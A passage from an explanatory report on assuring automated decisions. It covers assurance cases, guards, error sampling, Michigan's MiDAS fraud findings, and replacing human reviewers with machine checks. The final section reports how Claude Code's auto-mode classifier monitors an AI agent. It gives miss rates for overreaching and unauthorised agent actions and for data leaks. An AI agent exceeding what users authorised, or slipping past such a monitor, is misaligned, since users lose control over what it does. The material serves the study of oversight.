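ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews for AI. A certified agency has shown that it manages its software in an orderly way, but the certifier has not established what share of claimants got the right payment. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks whether certifiers are competent and is developing accreditation for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

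Other services look at the software itself, which is closer to what a claimant would want to know about. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes one from the British Standards Institution that assesses an organisation's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and records doubts about the claim. The main claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence or by still narrower claims. Engineers developed the method for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that other industries moved from codes of practice to assurance cases because experience taught them to address the hazards of each system in its own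 setting. A general standard can't list hazards this specific, such as the ways an agency's software misreads a particular employer's payslips.

The four models can support one another. Internal auditors can supply evidence for an assurance case, and an outside auditor can look for flaws in it. But only the assurance case starts from a claim about results, so it is the most useful model for testing whether the agency's layers work.

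### Resting confidence on simple guards

After an accident, many people ask why nobody tested the system more. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that testing alone can't justify the confidence that dangerous systems need. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. An airliner's critical systems may fail at most about once in a billion hours. Engineers would have to run them for about 115,000 years to show that by testing alone.

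Airliners still get certified because engineers also understand how they work. They list the hazards, derive requirements that would prevent them, and check the design against the requirements and the finished system against the design. They also check that any parts included for other reasons do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work gives engineers 95 per cent confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault, a trouble-free test justifies expecting a trouble-free period ten times as long. An operator can start with a few aircraft, needing confidence only for the first year, and use that year's experience to justify the next.

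Machine learning breaks this chain, because a model learns its behaviour from examples and nobody understands it well enough to explain why it will be right next time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives, which they regard as ends of a spectrum. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the model itself. In the *dependability* perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, engineers assume as little as possible about the model and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that they can fully understand.

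One example is a drone flown by a machine-learning system. The drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can tell whether it is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can then take over. Assessors need to understand only those two components, however strange the machine-learning system's decisions are.

A self-driving car is much harder to guard. A guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs the positions of other road users, and usually only machine learning can provide them. If the car's perception system misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same perception data will approve a manoeuvre that would hit her. An emergency brake with its own simple radar avoids this dependence, but it brakes crudely and covers only some accidents.

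Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several levels of defence, as in a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The strong assurance comes from the shutdown system. The limitation system mainly prevents shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. The designers can't simply multiply the levels' failure rates together, because they have no feasible way to prove that the levels fail independently.

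The benefits agency could copy this arrangement for overpayments. The decision software would correspond to the control system, the machine monitor to the limitation system, and the £3,000 ceiling to the shutdown. An assessor could confirm in an afternoon that the software cannot pay more than £3,000 a month, even if nobody can explain how the monitor scores a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also say logging may be a critical function, because investigators need logs after a failure. They mention how hard it was to demonstrate faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system.

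*AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, introduced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), suggests that the idea of AI "guardrails" may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. The criticism is reasonable, because a payment ceiling, a filter trained on past cases and a written instruction telling a chatbot to be fair could all be called guardrails, but an assessor can have far more confidence in the ceiling than in the instruction.

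### Decisions that have no simple guard

The ceiling protects the agency's budget but not a claimant whom the software wrongly refuses, and no equally simple check will protect her. To catch a wrong refusal, a guard needs information about what the claimant earned, who lives with her and whether the deposit in her account was wages or a loan. If it gets that information from the software that misread her payslip, it can't catch the error, just as the car's guard can't respond to a pedestrian it can't detect.

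Benefits decisions also have no safe fallback. A car can brake and a drone can land, but a benefits agency that stops making decisions leaves people without money. If its guard defaults to paying everyone whose eligibility is in doubt, the agency will overpay some people and may later demand the money back. Decisions about loans, job applications and parole are similar, since approval and refusal can both do harm and people disagree about which harm is worse.

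Bloomfield and Rushby discuss loan, job and parole decisions as a separate class and concede that guards for them often need machine learning too, which rules out strong assurance. For example, a guard that checks for racial bias may need a model to guess people's race if the organisation's files don't record it. But they argue that such decisions usually pose no immediate danger to life, so modest confidence may be enough, and ordinary statistical testing can provide it.

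If reviewers check 299 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the decisions are wrong. One person can do this in a couple of weeks, compared with 115,000 years for the airliner.

They also propose partial safeguards. For example, the agency could rerun each claim with the claimant's sex changed and compare the results. This would reveal software that uses sex directly, but it might miss software that infers sex from a job title, because the job title stays the same.

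Another guard would check the reason for a decision. Suppose the software refuses a woman who earns £900 a month, which is under the legal limit of £1,000, and explains that it would have approved her at £860. A short conventional program can reject that decision because the explanation contradicts the law, regardless of how the software reached its answer. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that explanations can be manipulated, and this guard would approve a refusal if the software had misread her income as £1,400.

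The reply works better for the average claimant than for an unusual one. If 400 of the agency's 880 remaining errors fall on 2,000 seasonal workers, one in five of those workers gets a wrong decision, even though the overall error rate is below 1 per cent. "Modest confidence" is also a judgement about how much the harm matters, and a disabled man who loses his only income may not agree that his case needs less assurance than a drone does. An agency can partly meet this objection by making separate assurance claims for the groups and decisions with the most at stake, and testing each one.

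A guard could also depend on the type of decision rather than its correctness. For example, a program can easily ensure that no refusal takes effect until a person has approved it. An assessor can verify that guard completely, but its value depends on how well caseworkers catch errors, and the agency's caseworkers miss 30 per cent of those in the decisions they review.

### An assurance case for the benefits agency

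Suppose the agency tells its minister that at most 1 per cent of its decisions stay wrong. On the invented figures, 880 of each month's 100,000 decisions stay wrong, or 0.88 per cent, so the claim is true. But nobody in the agency can see those errors, so the agency has to support its claim with samples.

The assurance case first needs to define what its claim covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls for a description of what is inside the system's boundary, what belongs to its environment and what is out of scope. For the agency, the software, the monitor and the caseworkers are inside the boundary, while claimants and their employers are the environment. Appeals are out of scope, so a decision "stays wrong" if it is wrong when the letter goes out, even if a panel later corrects it. Including the caseworkers is sensible.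 The BIG argument, a later approach to safety cases from York announced in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, likewise covers both the technology and the people and organisations around it.

One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000 errors. The agency can divide the claim into four parts.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' idea of an error matches the law | A lawyer's comparison of their instructions with the law | The instructions may contain the same wrong rule as the software |
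| At most 480 of the 6,500 flagged decisions stay wrong | Tests of how many errors caseworkers catch | The test errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| At most 520 of the 93,500 unflagged decisions are wrong | A random sample of 1,000, with 4 errors | The sample may be too small |
| The system is still the one that the agency tested | Logs of software versions, thresholds and staffing | Somebody may have changed a setting without recording it |

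If all four claims hold, at most 480 + 520 = 1,000 decisions stay wrong and the main claim follows.

#### What four errors in a thousand can prove

Four errors in 1,000 files is a rate of 0.4 per cent. At that rate, the 93,500 unflagged decisions would contain 374 errors. Adding the 480 gives 854, and an optimistic manager might report an error rate of 0.85 per cent.

But another random sample could easily have contained two errors or eight. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 out of 100 samples. For 4 errors in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 per cent, so the number of unflagged errors could plausibly be between about 100 and 955.

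lowest plausible total = 100 + 480 = 580, or 0.58 per cent

highest plausible total = 955 + 480 = 1,435, or about 1.43 per cent

The limit of 1 per cent lies inside this range, so the evidence neither establishes nor refutes the claim. The agency could honestly claim today that at most 1.5 per cent of decisions stay wrong, if the other three parts of the case hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to support a claim of "something useful", not only of "something measured". The agency measured something when it checked 1,000 files properly, but it has not shown that no more than 520 wrong decisions went out unflagged, which is the claim it needed to support.

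#### What would establish the claim

Bringing the top of the range below 1 per cent would take a larger sample, of about 12,500 unflagged files if errors turn up at the expected rate. A year of the agency's ordinary quality samples contains about 11,200 unflagged files, with about 48 errors. That puts the top of the range at 0.99 per cent by a common approximation and 1.01 per cent by a more cautious formula. A claim that it is below 1 per cent would therefore depend on the choice of formula, which makes it too weak to rely on heavily. The claim would also describe the year as a whole, not each month.

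The calculation also treats the number of errors that caseworkers missed, 480, as known, but the agency would have to estimate it. It could have a second reviewer recheck 500 of the flagged files that caseworkers had finished. The reviewer would find about 37 still wrong, which implies between 330 and 630 missed errors a month. To allow for both uncertainties, the agency would need to check roughly 20,000 unflagged files and 2,000 flagged ones. That would take two people about a year, and sampling variation would still leave the top of the range above 1 per cent nearly half the time.

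The money might do more good if it were spent on improving the caseworkers' checks rather than on reviewers. Suppose that with more time per file the caseworkers caught 85 per cent of flagged errors, leaving 240 instead of 480. The true rate would fall to 0.64 per cent. If the caseworkers' misses are again taken as known, a sample of about 2,300 unflagged files would then normally be enough, instead of 12,500, because it takes far less evidence to show that a system meets its target when its error rate is well below the limit.

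#### Doubts that a larger sample can't remove

In an assurance case, a *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that incident monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day. If somebody raises a defeater against the evidence for this claim, the organisation must refute it, fix the problem, or openly accept it as a residual doubt, a risk that remains if the system goes ahead. The remaining doubt in the example is about how quickly monitoring detects an attack, not whether it can, so the analysis treats it as minor. But the method sets no threshold for how strong evidence must be, so the people responsible have to propose one.

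For the agency, the most serious defeater is that its reviewers might follow the same mistaken rule as its software. If that rule is the yearly average of earnings, up to 3,000 wrong refusals would pass as correct, and the true rate would be close to 4 per cent. Even a sample of a million files would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The lawyer's comparison takes far less work, and the agency should do it first.

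A milder defeater is that reviewers miss some of the errors in the sample. If they recognise four out of five, the top of the range rises from 1.43 to about 1.67 per cent. The agency can plant known errors in the reviewers' files to measure how many they miss. It might accept other doubts as residual, such as the 49 or so errors a month that caseworkers may add by changing correct decisions, and allow for them in its total.

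Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard than most organisations could meet. They want an assurance case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion, and they allow only residual doubts that pose negligible risk. They acknowledge that many uses of AI don't need this much assurance, but say it is hard to decide which parts of a full case to relax and by how much. An agency that relaxes any part should at least record what it relaxed and who agreed.

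The case also has to change with the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes how the structure of a case evolves as people assess doubts and find out what evidence they can get. After launch, the agency's monitoring should trigger a review of the case. If the change detector shows a jump in claims with irregular earnings, or a manager adjusts the threshold, the agency needs to check which of the case's four narrower claims still hold for the system it now runs.

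### The state of assurance in 2026

Governments have begun to build an assurance industry and, in a few places, to require its services. Most of this activity concerns assurance providers or the developers of the most advanced models, and very little of it would directly affect a benefits agency.

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. According to the roadmap, the quality of what these companies sell is unclear, technical standards are still developing, and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

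The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with professionals. It feared that certifying processes too early would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make methods harder to update. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Progress since then has mostly been preparatory. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the June 2026 launch of a government-supported consortium chaired by BCS. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on all three was under way a year after the roadmap appeared. techUK, which represents technology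 companies, wrote in June that organisations want assurance but the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet exist.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

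The law concerns catastrophic risks from the models. If a bank used one of these models to refuse loans, the audit would not examine the refusals.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that the minimum standards were to apply to AI audits under any state statute. Such a register regulates auditors but doesn't by itself require anyone to have an audit.

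**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it is legally unenforceable. In Bovens's terms, a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no formal consequence.

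Voluntary demand for assurance is weak. Pratt lists several reasons, including unclear expectations from regulators and companies' worries about exposing their systems. At the Glasgow workshop, 46 per cent of the 76 people who answered a question picked legislation as a promising way to increase demand. The respondents had an interest in assurance, so the vote is weak evidence of what other companies or the public would support.

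### Independence, access and paperwork

Three objections apply to nearly all these schemes, and they would apply to an auditor whom the benefits agency hired.

The client usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client. The Illinois law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software reseller. That would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the developer still has to hire and pay the auditor. California's register might do more if the state removed auditors for misconduct. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarises the bill as it stood in March 2026, mentions a ban on conflicts of interest and a system for reporting misconduct.

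Complete independence has a drawback too, because outsiders know less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how America's aviation regulator relies on designated engineers inside the industry, on the grounds that only people who work on an aircraft know it well enough to anticipate its hazards. They call the arrangement obviously vulnerable to capture by the manufacturers, and cite the scandal over MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. They add that the regulator has since strengthened the arrangement and that it has otherwise worked well. For the benefits agency, a reasonable compromise would be to let its own staff write the assurance case and have an outside body, such as the public auditor, choose and pay the people who challenge it.

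Access is the more practical problem. The UK government's roadmap reports that assurance providers often struggle to get the information they need because clients worry about trade secrets, put commercial deadlines first, or have never organised their records. The access required ranges from documents alone to the inner workings of a model, depending on the service. Some of these problems have technical solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure environments in which evaluators can examine a system without taking anything away.

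To test the agency's 1 per cent claim, an auditor needs a list of all 93,500 unflagged decisions from which to draw a sample, the original payslips, and permission to ring claimants. The auditor may not need the source code. An agency could hand over all its software and still prevent a proper audit by choosing the sample itself.

The last objection is that audits check paperwork. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Illinois law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". The developer must comply with, among other things, a safety framework that it writes itself. The law prescribes topics for the framework, but a developer that makes modest commitments and keeps them could still get a good report. Cooley (2026), another law firm, is more hopeful and sees the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes operate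 as intended. That would be an improvement, but a process can operate as intended and still miss most errors.

Paperwork audits can find problems that would obstruct any later attempt to hold the agency to account, such as a monitor threshold that nobody has approved or a log that doesn't record overrides. But an agency with perfect records would pass such an audit even if its income rule were wrong.

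An agency can find out whether an audit will test its decisions or only its paperwork by asking the auditor what result would make it fail. If the auditor mentions only missing documents, the audit can't support a claim about wrong decisions. If the auditor will draw a random sample of unflagged files, judge them against the law and publish the error rate with its range of uncertainty, the agency could fail even if all its documents are in order.

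## Replacing human oversight with machines

In the invented benefits agency, caseworkers spend about 1,083 hours a month checking flagged files and still miss 30 per cent of the errors in them. A manager who wants to save money might ask whether software could check the files instead.

### Three kinds of replacement

"Replacing human oversight" can mean any of three arrangements:

- **No review:** the software decides, and neither a person nor another program examines the decision before it takes effect.
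- **Machine review:** a second program approves or blocks each decision in place of a caseworker.
- **Policy-only oversight:** people choose the rules and thresholds and read the overall results, but don't look at individual cases.

A layered design can include machine review, and the agency's monitor is already a step towards it. The design also needs people to set policy, such as the monitor's threshold. Machine review and policy-setting replace human oversight only if the agency removes everyone who looks at individual cases. Without any review, nothing can stop a wrong decision before it does harm, and appeals or audits can only repair the damage later. Having no review is therefore incompatible with layering for the decisions it covers, though an agency might accept it for trivial ones, such as when to send a reminder.

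### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began processing claims with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the state spent about $44 million on it and hoped to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) cites a state report that described the system as designed to work without human intervention.

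MiDAS compared information from claimants and employers, and a discrepancy could lead to a finding of fraud that no agency employee had reviewed. Some discrepancies arose because the agency spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. The agency would attribute $500 to every week, so she would appear to have hidden wages while out of work.

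Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl describes a former client, a disabled veteran, who had received $8,946 in benefits and faced another $43,846 in penalties. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and the agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

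The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed earlier ones. Associated Press (2017) reported the first results. The agency gave interim figures for further cases in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final totals in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

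| Results published | Cases reviewed | Who made the original finding | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 22,427 | The computer alone | 20,965 (93%) |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | The computer, with some staff involvement | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| August 2017 (final) | 40,195 | The computer alone | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | 22,589 | The computer, then an investigator | 44% |

The final totals cover all 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, including those from the earlier reviews. The agency reversed about 70 per cent of these findings. Kohl applies the 93 per cent figure to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but it describes only the first 22,427. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 computer-only cases, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining computer-only cases.

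### Why the two error rates are hard to compare

Staff involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, from 85 to 44 per cent, but nobody randomly assigned cases to the computer or to an investigator. The computer started every case and passed on only some of them. If those had the strongest evidence, fewer of the findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had contributed nothing. The agency's categories also shifted, since it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May and 22,589 in August.

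A reversal didn't always mean the original finding was false. In the May figures, 72 per cent of reversals involved findings based on averaged quarterly wages, a method the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some claimants may have worked while claiming, but the agency could no longer prove it.

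These reversals are more informative than the difference between the two rates. About 4,900 of the findings with staff involvement had depended on averaged wages. The investigators hadn't prevented those findings, probably because they relied on the same averages as the computer. This looks like a common-cause failure, which more investigators using the same method would not have fixed.

In another 15 per cent of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer who had contacted the claimant at the start might have prevented the fraud finding. In its final summary, the agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Software could have calculated what they owed from wage records, but those records don't show whether someone meant to deceive.

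MiDAS is therefore strong evidence against letting software make findings of fraud without review, but it provides little evidence of how much a human reviewer adds.

### Appeals, refunds and the settlement

In February 2016 Michigan's auditor general reported that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings appealed to them, dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency. In cases that didn't involve fraud, judges sided with the agency 21 per cent of the time, according to FOX 17. Appealed cases aren't a random sample, but the 8 per cent figure was still a clear warning.

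Appeals protected few claimants, however, settling only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total. Kohl explains that the agency sent many notices to old addresses, sometimes six or more years after the claimant had last dealt with it. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency treated the finding as final, even if the notice had never arrived.

By 2019 the agency had refunded more than $20.8 million, but about 500 people had yet to collect their money, the Michigan Governor's Office reported in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Compensation for the harm took longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's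 *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

About 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That is less than $7,000 each on average, before any legal costs. Michigan Public (2022) reported that many others who had been falsely accused got nothing, because eligibility depended partly on when the state had first taken their money.

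A forum did impose consequences, but only after nearly nine years. The state reassigned the agency's former head to special projects. A later director said the lawsuit had shown "the limitations of our existing computer system", although wage averaging was the agency's own practice. According to Kohl, the supplier claimed the system was working as the state intended.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar approach on a national scale. It sent tens of thousands of benefit recipients letters requiring them to prove they didn't owe money. According to Charette, writing in 2018 before the scheme ended, more than 20 per cent of the letters were mistaken or greatly overstated the debt. The government insisted the system was working as intended and rejected a parliamentary group's call to halt it. Robodebt also had staff, but adding people to such a scheme does little good if their targets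 reward the wrong result.

### The case for machine-only oversight

No second program checked MiDAS's findings, so advocates of machine review can fairly say that Michigan never tried what they propose. Their argument has three premises:

1. **Volume:** software makes more decisions than people can check.
2. **Accuracy:** human reviewers add little accuracy to the decisions they do check.
3. **Measurement:** organisations can test and improve machine checks more easily than human ones.

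They conclude that software should check individual decisions while people set the policy.

Emre Kazim argues in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) that AI systems produce too much activity for people to monitor. He notes that a single fraud-detection model may assess millions of transactions an hour, and that the record of an AI agent's actions can be too long for anyone to interpret. He wants independent AI systems to monitor the others in real time, under limits that people set. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, so he has a commercial interest in this approach.

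Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed something similar a decade earlier. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), they argued that AI programs are too opaque for people to oversee unaided, and may drift from their instructions as they learn. So they called for "AI Guardians", programs that monitor, audit or question other programs. For example, a guardian could monitor a self-driving car to make sure it didn't learn to speed from other drivers. A guardian doesn't have to be cleverer than the system it guards. The Etzionis compare it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the electrical system it protects.

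The legal scholar Aziz Huq provides the most careful support for the premises about accuracy and measurement. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people should have a right to have a human being make decisions about them. He considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- human decisions might be more accurate overall;
- people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons;
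- the state might owe people reasoned, individual consideration;
- machine decisions might have harmful effects on society, such as concentrating power.

Huq finds that none of the four justifies a general right. On accuracy, he points out that machines can make fewer errors than people. His example is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

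Huq also doubts that a decision can be purely a machine's, because people choose the model, its training data and its settings. A right to a human decision would therefore concern when people are involved, requiring someone to take part after the software had assessed a particular case. Huq tentatively prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese puts the idea more simply as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

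None of these writers wants to remove people altogether. Huq relies on courts, the Etzionis want people to have the final say and an off switch, and Kazim calls his model layered. The strict version, in which no person ever looks at an individual case, goes further than any of them proposes.

### Whether the premises hold

Nobody can check millions of transactions an hour, and some harm happens too fast for people to prevent. At Citigroup, automatic blocks stopped orders that a person had let through. But people may still be able to check the decisions that matter most.

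Michigan had few enough computer-only fraud findings that employees could have reviewed them all. There were fewer than 90 per working day, so even if each had taken an employee a full day, about 90 people could have handled them, far fewer than the 400 whose jobs the state wanted to cut.

The premise about accuracy has better support now than when Huq wrote in 2020. He said there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning, but the mammography experiment has since provided some. Green's critique of human-oversight rules also supports the premise. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that people often perform badly when they review algorithms' output. But they don't conclude that machines should decide alone, because automated decisions tend to favour whatever is easy to quantify and ignore the rest.

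The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person investigated the result. A caseworker who sees only the flag will rarely do that, so the evidence of poor review supports giving reviewers better information as much as it supports removing them.

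The strongest premise for replacing human oversight is that machines are easier to measure than people. An agency can run a program on thousands of test cases overnight, change a setting and run it again, and the program won't perform better just because it is being tested. But the agency still needs to know the right answers, and a second model used to supply them may make the same errors as the first. The agency can also measure people by planting errors in the cases they review, though this is slower.

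Measurements help only if somebody acts on them. The Michigan agency could have learned from how its decisions fared on appeal that something was badly wrong. Charette says the agency instead defended MiDAS against internal warnings, while the penalties brought in large sums. A better machine check would not have removed that financial incentive.

### What the conclusion leaves out

Even if all three premises were true for the benefits agency and it replaced its caseworkers with a second program, people would still have to decide what counts as an error. If they made averaged wages the standard, as Michigan did, the second program would confirm the first one's mistakes.

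Huq sets his own limits on where machines should decide. He excludes decisions that have too little historical data, nothing suitable to predict, or an ethical element. Welfare decisions generally fall within his limits, but a finding of fraud may not, because it depends on intent and carries blame. An agency that followed Huq might automate the calculation of an overpayment and leave any accusation of fraud to a person.

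Somebody also has to check the program that does the monitoring. If a third program does this, it will need checking too. The Etzionis' off switch is useful only to a person who knows when to press it, and people who set policy and read only the totals may not know. In Michigan, the totals showed five times as many suspected frauds and a great deal more money, and the agency declared the system a success. Somebody had to look at individual cases to discover that the findings were wrong. Policy-only oversight therefore can't work by itself. At a minimum, it needs people to check a random sample of cases against fresh evidence.

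Machine-only oversight has an advantage for accountability, because there is no caseworker to blame. Kazim says that accountability moves up to the people who design the system and own its results. That would be fairer than blaming an employee who has two minutes per file. But managers can also blame the software or its supplier, as happened in Michigan. Naming the responsible manager before launch would make that harder.

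The Etzionis hoped that guardians could help trace responsibility too. In *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), they imagine a bank whose lending software turns down black applicants with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it accepts. A court wants to know whether the bank intended this or the software picked up the pattern from the data. The Etzionis say no human expert could tell by reading the program, and suggest that another AI program could. Such a program might well identify which variables affected the decisions. But evidence of the bank's intentions is more likely to be in its instructions to the developers, its emails and its test reports, so the court would still need the records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend.

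People also need somewhere to contest a decision. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq warns that individual appeals can make matters worse. He imagines that mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades. If the grades were right and the reviewers raise them anyway, the appeals add errors. He therefore wants reviews of how the whole system performs.

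That is a good reason to review whole systems as well, but a poor one for abolishing appeals. Michigan's problem was that too few people appealed. A review of the whole system may also improve the software without restoring anyone's payment. A claimant trying to show that the software was badly calibrated would need error rates that only the agency has. Huq's reference to industry standards may not help much either, since Kohl reports that most American states have bought similar systems for flagging claims.

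The law already limits replacing human oversight entirely with machines. In Britain, for example, people have a right to ask for human intervention. According to Kohl, US federal guidance now prevents states from letting automated systems decide unemployment claims without human review.

### AI agents that no longer ask for approval

The best-documented case so far of machine review replacing human approval is in programming. Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands for the user. By default it used to ask the user for permission. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later at 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off, so without machine review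 many users would have had no review.

In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead of the user. The tool lets safe actions through, such as reading a file, and sends riskier ones to a fast filter with instructions to block anything doubtful. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again more carefully. It sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic published these error rates:

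| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The careful second check removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but let through more actions that should have been blocked. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. These mistakes, like the Michigan fraud findings, were about what a person had meant.

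Anthropic warned that the classifier was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, but in August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In October it announced an extension to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' blocking rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

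As a second layer, the testers would have caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted the user all day. The main problem was that the testers caught too few commands overall. Their misses were only weakly correlated with the classifier's, at about 0.09, so missing the same commands was a smaller problem.

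This is good evidence for the premise about accuracy, at least for people who face a long series of routine prompts. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong click. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the developer that published the results wanted to change the default. In an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 81 per cent of the unauthorised actions, according to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

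Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. As with the Michigan figures, the groups were not randomly assigned. Users chose their own mode and may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

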